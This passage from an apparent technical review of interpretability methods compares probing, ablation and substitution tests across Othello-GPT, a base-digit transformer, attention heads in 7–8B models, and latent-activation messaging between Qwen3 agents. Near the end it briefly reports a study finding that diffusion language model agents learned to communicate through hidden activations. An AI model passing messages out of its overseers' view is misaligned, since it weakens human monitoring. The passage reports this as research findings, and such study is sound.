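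In Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, 49 of 154 successes for verbs and 10 of 71 for pronouns had an HPC above 1 when one main direction was excluded. Excluding four gave similar proportions. All these cases occurred at the last token in layer 20. At the same place, whole-vector swaps and mean-difference shifts produced no such cases, and ordinary DAS produced 2 among 808 successes. The neurons involved were ones the model normally uses, but their activations were pushed outside their usual range.

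Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because, without a planted pathway to switch off, nobody can confirm that the model reached the answer by an unusual route. Clamping could also overstate the dependence if later layers respond to it, as they do in self-repair.

In the models with planted pathways, an HPC above 1 caught 80–94% of wrong-mechanism successes that used visible pathways, but at most 2.6% of those that used in-range pathways. The low rates in GPT-2 and Pythia are therefore good evidence that standard interventions seldom depend on neurons leaving their usual range in these tasks, but almost no evidence about whether they depend on unusual combinations of ordinary values.

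### Checks to run on a successful swap

These checks all assume that the swap has already produced the predicted verb on new prompts:

| Check | How to run it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-component swap | Swap the component's whole activation. Be suspicious if only the chosen direction works | It can't rule out two real copies of number that normally cancel |
| Removing the ignored part | For a direction in an MLP's hidden neurons, remove the part its output ignores, rescale the rest to length 1 and repeat the swap | The residual stream may have no part that every later component ignores |
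| Adding the divergence elsewhere | Follow the three-step procedure from Grant and colleagues | It was unreliable on planted pathways and may miss effects in other contexts |
| Range clamping | Calculate the HPC from ordinary prompts with the same verb | It misses most in-range combinations, and anything in attention heads or above other tokens |
| Projection and clamping | Move later activations towards nearby ordinary ones before clamping | It was close to chance on pronouns in GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-7B |
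| New contexts | Repeat the swap with different text before and after the phrase | A dormant change may need a context nobody tried |

Clamping also needs a control to show which wrong mechanisms it can detect. A tester can plant a silent unit and an in-range pathway in a copy of the model, repeat the interventions, and report how many of the successes that use each one are detected. Suppose clamping detects 90% of those that use the silent unit and 2% of those that use the in-range pathway. If no successful swap in the original model has an HPC above 1, the tester can report that the swaps probably don't depend on normally silent units, but can't rule out that they depend on in-range combinations.

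## Studies in which the tests agree and disagree

Few studies apply probing, removal and substitution to the same network. Four that combine at least two of these tests reach quite different conclusions, partly because they test different claims: that a network uses a variable, that it passes an intermediate result along a certain route, that an attention head holds a reusable state, and that one model uses the activations another model sends it.

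### A board state learned from lists of moves

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict moves in the board game Othello in *Emergent World Representations*. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The researchers trained the network on 20 million games of random legal moves, written as lists of squares, and gave it no information about the board or the rules. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. When the training data left out one of the four possible opening moves, the rate was still only 0.02%, so memorised games can't explain the result.

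The proposed variable is whether each square is black, white or empty. Linear probes for it had error rates of at least 20%, compared with 27–29% on an untrained network. Two-layer nonlinear probes had an error rate of 1.7% at the trained network's best layer, compared with about 26% on an untrained network.

The untrained control shows that a nonlinear probe can't work out the board from any network's activations. It doesn't rule out the possibility, described in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, that the trained network keeps only a record of the moves and the probe has learned enough of the rules to reconstruct the board. An intervention can help test this, because if the board exists only in the probe's calculation, editing it shouldn't make the network predict the moves that are legal on the new board.

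Li and colleagues edited one square at a time. They used gradient descent to change the activation at the last move until the probe reported, say, a white disc in place of a black one. They then ran the next layer, edited its output too, and continued to the end of the network. If the edited board had N legal moves, they took the network's N highest-scoring moves and added the number of illegal moves among them to the number of legal moves missing from them, so each wrong choice counts twice.

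Without an edit, the network's predictions had an average of 2.68 errors when scored against the changed board. Edits starting at layer 4 reduced this to 0.12, or one wrong move in about 17 boards. On boards that legal play can't produce, the edits reduced the errors from 2.59 to 0.06, so the network wasn't simply recalling positions from training. The scoring also partly checks isolation, because an edit that disturbed other squares would often change which moves the network predicted.

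#### A better choice of variable

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had failed because of how the squares were labelled. The network represents each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), and these labels switch every turn.

Suppose a coordinate is 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". A black disc gives 1 on black's turns and −1 on white's, and a white disc gives the reverse, so both average 0. A linear probe therefore can't distinguish the colours, although it can still detect empty squares. When Nanda and colleagues used "mine", "yours" and "empty" as the labels, the probe's accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.6% at the best layer.

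The researchers could then edit a square by adding the probe's direction to the activations at every layer. Errors averaged 0.10 after changing a disc's owner and 0.02 after removing a disc, compared with about 2.7 without an edit.

#### Whether the network needs the board

All these edits substitute a value, so they show that the board representation can control the moves, but not that the network always needs it. From about the 30th move, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board, even when they looked only for the squares that make each move legal. Edits in this half of the game still worked, with 0.112 errors compared with 1.988 without an edit. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network may have several circuits for predicting moves, including simpler ones for late positions.

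The edits also worked only when they covered enough layers. Nanda and colleagues suggest that later layers may still use what earlier layers wrote to the residual stream, or that self-repair may undo the edit. Li and colleagues returned to this result in 2025 and compared the stream to scratch paper on which several layers write the board state while others are already using it.

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, came closer to testing necessity, though they removed neurons that respond to the board rather than the board representation itself. They found neurons that are active when a certain pattern, such as one diagonal line, makes a move legal, and set them to zero. They then compared positions where that pattern made the move legal with control positions where a different pattern did. Outside the middle of the board, the move's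 probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of the test positions and 8% of the controls. This difference indicates that the neurons contribute to the predicted rule, but the probability did not fall that far in most test positions, which suggests that other mechanisms contribute too.

#### Later confirmations

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and found that the models learned very similar board features. They call this considerably stronger evidence than earlier work provided. Similarity between models is evidence about what the activations contain, but it does not show how the networks use them.

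In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) repeated the edits in networks that had learned two versions of the game. In one version, trapped discs disappear instead of changing colour. The probe directions for this version were only moderately similar to those for ordinary Othello (a cosine of about 0.67, where 1 means the same direction). Yet editing one game's board with the other game's directions worked nearly as well as using its own. This supports the claim that the represented board controls the moves, but it also shows that a successful edit doesn't identify the exact direction the network uses. Chawla and colleagues edited all eight layers and warn that such edits may be stronger than necessary.

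### Intermediate results that the output does not read

In Othello-GPT, the edits confirmed what the probes had suggested. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, describe a network in which they did not. They trained ten-layer transformers on a task with an explicit formula. Given a number N, a base B and a digit position D, the network has to produce the digit

y = ⌊N/B^D⌋ mod B.

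The brackets mean rounding down, and "mod B" means the remainder after division by B. In base 7, for example, 500 is written 1313, because 500 = 1 × 343 + 3 × 49 + 1 × 7 + 3. Position 0 is the rightmost digit, so the digit at D = 1 is 1.

The numbers ran from 0 to 999 and the bases from 2 to 30. Three separately trained networks averaged 99.83% on combinations of number and base that they had not seen in training. The formula suggests that they might compute the answer in four steps, so Darade and Thorat trained linear probes for the result of each step. They measured success by R², the share of the variation that a probe predicts:

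| Quantity | Value for N = 500, B = 7, D = 1 | Best place to read it | R² of the probe | R² from N, B and D alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B^D | 7 | Above the token for D, layer 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| N/B^D | 71.4 | Above the token for D, layer 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| N/B^D, rounded down | 71 | Above the token for D, layer 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| The answer | 1 | Above the first digit of the answer, layer 9 | 0.94 | 0.33 |

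The last column comes from a linear model that received only the three input numbers, so simple correlations with the input can't explain the probes' success. A second control was less favourable, because the intermediate quantities were already substantially decodable from networks with random weights. Training closed at most 98% of the remaining gap to a perfect score for B^D, but at most 33% for the two quotients.

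The token for D comes after N and B in the prompt, so attention can gather information about all three numbers there. The probes therefore suggest that the network computes the quotient in the layers above this token, and that the positions producing the answer's two digits read it from there.

#### What the output positions read

Darade and Thorat tested whether the network needs this route by blocking attention from the output positions to the token for D. Blocking it in every layer reduced accuracy to 32%, so the network depends on the route for most of its answers. Blocking only layers 4–9 had almost no effect, and blocking layers 2–9 left accuracy at 91%. When they blocked layer 1 as well, accuracy fell to 35%. The output positions therefore depend most on the information they receive in layer 1, which comes before the layers where the quotients are easiest to decode.

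The timing alone doesn't settle what they read, because the quotients are already fairly decodable in early layers. Darade and Thorat therefore replaced what the output positions read from this token with the values from a donor prompt that differed in only one of the three numbers. They did this in every layer and left the rest of the network's input unchanged. For the example of 500 in base 7 at position 1, the two hypotheses make these predictions:

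| Donor prompt | Donor's quotient, rounded down | Answer if the output reads the quotient | Answer if it reads only D | What the networks did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N = 300, B = 7, D = 1 | 42 | 0 | 1 | Kept the original answer in 100% of cases |
| N = 500, B = 8, D = 1 | 62 | 6 | 1 | Kept the original answer in 100% of cases |
| N = 500, B = 7, D = 2 | 10 | 3 | 3 | Gave the donor's answer in 99.84% of cases |

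The donors shown are examples, and the last column gives the results for all donors of each kind. Only the first two kinds can distinguish the hypotheses, and the results for both show that the output positions read D, not the quotient. Redundancy probably doesn't explain the lack of effect, because replacing the same values almost always changed the answer when the donor differed in D.

The network might still combine the three numbers somewhere else before the output. To check, Darade and Thorat searched backwards from the output positions for attention connections whose removal lowered accuracy. When they kept about 20% of the possible connections, accuracy was 93.4%. In these circuits, N, B and D reached the output by mostly separate routes. Across 27 runs of the search at different thresholds, they found a connection between the separate parts of the prompt, from the marker for N to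 the marker for B, in only three.

The search finds one set of connections that is enough for the task, but not the only one. Darade and Thorat also haven't worked out how the output positions combine the three numbers, so the network may compute the quotient there. They therefore limit their claim to the routes they tested. In Harding's terms, the activations above the token for D meet the information criterion for the quotient, but the test gives no evidence that the network uses that information to produce the answer.

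### Heads that can be repaired but not transferred

An attention head can also pass several tests without holding the variable researchers attribute to it. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) studied heads in three models from before 2025: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. The prompts covered arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and times. In the time prompts, the model has to find the time a certain number of hours before or after a given time, so the variable is whether to add or subtract.

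Quirke first set heads to zero to find those whose removal harmed one type of prompt more than the others. In 13 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt type (counting a control set of factual questions as a type), a group of five heads clearly met this condition. Probes on such groups identified the prompt type with 76–93% accuracy, but random heads from the same layers separated the types at least as well, which weakens the evidence from the probes.

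In the next test, *same-prompt repair*, Quirke removed a head, restored its normal output at some of the tokens, and measured how much of the damage this undid. On time prompts in Qwen, removing the best group of heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, compared with at most 0.486 on other types of prompt. Restoring the output of the group's leading head over the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage from removing that head, while restoring it over the answer's tokens repaired 6%. The head therefore has most of its effect while the model reads the prompt, as one would expect if it records the operation.

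The last test was an interchange intervention between prompts. If the head holds the operation, moving its activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt should make the model add. The log-probability of the addition prompt's answer rose by 1.209, making that answer about 3.4 times as probable. But the corresponding rise was 1.338 when both prompts called for the same operation. The activation had therefore transferred general information about the other prompt rather than the operation specifically.

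#### The controls and what they found

Quirke used four controls:

- **Same computation:** the two prompts call for the same operation, so a similar effect means that the swap doesn't transfer the operation specifically.
- **Same answer:** the prompts call for different operations but have the same answer, so a similar effect may come from the answer itself.
- **Same prompt:** the head receives its own activation, which should change nothing.
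- **Matched random change:** a random change of the same size serves as a baseline.

Quirke also required the model's preferred answer to change, since a small shift in probability could show influence without showing a transfer of the operation. None of the eight heads or groups with strong repair at the prompt's tokens passed. These are the individual heads:

| Model and task | Damage repaired | Change in log-probability of the other prompt's answer | Why it fails |
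|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, times | 82% | +1.209 | The same-computation control had a larger effect |
| Llama, digits | 100% | +0.001 | Almost no effect |
| Llama, comparisons, first head | 95% | −0.210 | Wrong direction |
| Llama, comparisons, second head | 104% | −0.015 | Wrong direction |
| Mistral, dates | 102% | +0.001 | Almost no effect |
| Mistral, comparisons | 95% | +0.126 | Controls had similar effects |

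Repair and transfer can disagree for the same reason that ablation and patching can. If a head adds the same vector on every prompt and later layers depend on it, restoring that vector repairs all the damage, but swapping it between prompts changes nothing. A head could also pass the first three tests without contributing to the choice of operation, if it adds a little decodable information that later layers ignore. This is one possible explanation for the heads with almost no effect. Quirke suggests only that some of them may help maintain the prompt's context.

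#### How far the negative result reaches

A failed transfer is informative only if the method can detect a transferable state when there is one. In one check, Quirke added a vector that encodes a task to a Qwen prompt that didn't specify the task, and the success rate rose from 27% to 80%. But the same vector had no effect on prompts that explicitly called for the opposite task, which is the kind of prompt the main experiment used.

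Quirke trained three small transformers to add or subtract according to a cue. Only one developed a compact state that carried the operation. Intervening on that state produced the opposite operation's answer 94% of the time, while random changes of the same size did so at most 33% of the time. The method can therefore override an explicit instruction, but this was shown only for a state in the residual stream of one small network. Quirke had no such check for attention heads in the large models, where other heads may recover the original operation from the unchanged words of the prompt.

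In an extension to longer calculations, Quirke found a direction in Qwen that distinguished plus from minus in prompts of the form (a ± b) × c, then added it to try to make the model switch operations. The model never switched in 32 trials from plus to minus or in 32 from minus to plus, so the true rate for each is probably below 11%. In one of these two cases, the intervention barely affected the output, which makes that half of the result weaker. A similar attempt in Llama failed its preliminary checks, so it isn't evidence either way.

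Quirke ran the full transfer test with controls in only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and computation. The prompts used fixed templates, with 25 items of each type, and the main comparison lacks complete confidence intervals. Quirke also left out MLPs and didn't search systematically for combinations of heads that might carry the operation together. The study therefore shows that necessity, decodability and repair, even together, are not evidence of a transferable operation, but it doesn't rule one out in these models.

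### Messages between separate models

In some systems of several language models, one model (the sender) passes activations instead of text to another (the receiver). *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) tests one such system, LatentMAS, using Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. The message consists of keys and values from the sender's attention layers. The receiver can attend to these alongside its own keys and values, and it gives the final answer.

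Zhang and Emu compared four settings while keeping the receiver's own context fixed:

- **No message.**
- **Current-example message:** the sender's message about the question the receiver has to answer.
- **Other-example message:** the sender's message about a different question from the same test set, with roughly the same length.
- **Self-generated message:** a message that the receiver produces for itself with the same amount of computation.

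They defined five measurements. The first resembles a probe, and the others are interventions:

| Measurement | What it compares | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Positive signalling | The message and a fact about the sender, here whether its own answer is right | Does the message carry this information? |
| Positive listening | The receiver's predicted probabilities with the current message and with none | Does it matter that there is a message? |
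| Causal influence of communication | The predicted probabilities with the current message and with another example's | Does it matter which message it is? |
| Content-attributable gain | Accuracy with the current message minus accuracy with another example's | Does content about this question help? |
| Self-substitution gap | Accuracy with the current message minus accuracy with a self-generated one | Does a separate sender help? |

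Many studies of such systems report only how much accuracy changes when the models can communicate. Zhang and Emu split this change into two parts:

current − none = (other − none) + (current − other).

The first part is the effect of receiving a message about the wrong question, and the second is the content-attributable gain. They used three test sets: school arithmetic problems (GSM8K), multiple-choice science questions (ARC-Challenge) and competition mathematics (MATH-500). The results are in percentage points:

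| Test set and model | Total effect of the message | Effect of another example's message | Content-attributable gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 4B | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| GSM8K, 8B | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| ARC-Challenge, 4B | −0.63 | −2.97 | +2.34 |
| ARC-Challenge, 8B | 0.00 | −1.56 | +1.56 |
| MATH-500, 4B | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| MATH-500, 8B | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |

In the first row, the total effect is close to zero because it combines two opposite effects, and the confidence intervals of both exclude zero. The receiver clearly responds to the content of the message. It did 5.17 points better with the right message than with the wrong one, but slightly better still with no message, so the right message only did less harm than the wrong one. This is the spoofing problem from ablation studies.

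The 4B model's result on MATH-500 is better evidence of useful communication than the 8B model's result, although the total gains alone would not show this. The message raised the 4B model's accuracy by 15 points, and 6.67 of those points depended on the message being about the right question (confidence interval 0.42 to 12.50). The 8B model gained 10 points, but a message about a different question produced all but 1.88 of them, and the confidence interval for that remainder includes zero.

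On GSM8K, the 4B model scored 2 points higher with its own message than with a separate sender's, though the interval includes zero. On MATH-500, the 8B model scored 10 points higher with the sender's message than with its own, with an interval from 2.5 to 20. The sender's message also gave a 10-point gain over no message, so the model's own message gave no gain. A message about a different question therefore helped this model more than its own message about the right one. The comparison doesn't show why, but it makes the transfer of specific content an unlikely explanation for most of the gain.

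Changes in the receiver's first-token probabilities were a poor predictor of accuracy. Some messages changed these probabilities a lot without improving the answers, and on MATH-500 accuracy rose even in runs where the probabilities changed little.

The samples were small, with 40 to 100 questions per model and test set, and the MATH-500 results come from a single run. None of the reported intervals for the content-attributable gain or the self-substitution gap was narrow enough to call an effect negligible. Zhang and Emu give no results for positive signalling, so their study doesn't show whether information that a probe could find in the messages went unused.

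*Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) reports causal evidence that diffusion language models can learn to communicate through hidden activations. This communication depends on adapters trained for each task, and reusing the adapters on other tasks gave no detectable benefit. The result is therefore evidence that the models can communicate on the tasks they were trained for, but not that they learned a code they could use more generally.

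### The four verdicts compared

| Case | Decodable? | Necessary? | Effect of substitution | Main controls | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board state in Othello-GPT | Yes, with up to 99.6% accuracy | Not tested directly. Removing neurons that respond to board patterns had a partial effect | Predicted moves followed the edited board | Untrained network, no edit, impossible boards | The network uses the board state, perhaps alongside other mechanisms |
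| Quotient in the base-digit network | Yes, with an R² of 0.96 | The route is needed for most answers, but this doesn't show that the quotient is | Only a change in D affected the answer | Raw inputs, untrained networks, donors differing in one number | The output positions don't read the quotient from the place where it is most decodable |
| Operation in attention heads | Task information was, though random heads did as well | The heads were, for most types of prompt | No clean transfer of the operation | Same computation, same answer, same prompt, random change | The heads matter, but there is no evidence that they hold a transferable operation |
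| Messages between two models | No results reported | Removing the message lowered accuracy on MATH-500 but had little effect on the other test sets | The effect of the right content varied with the model and test set | Another example's message, self-generated message | The receiver sometimes uses the content, but total accuracy doesn't show when |
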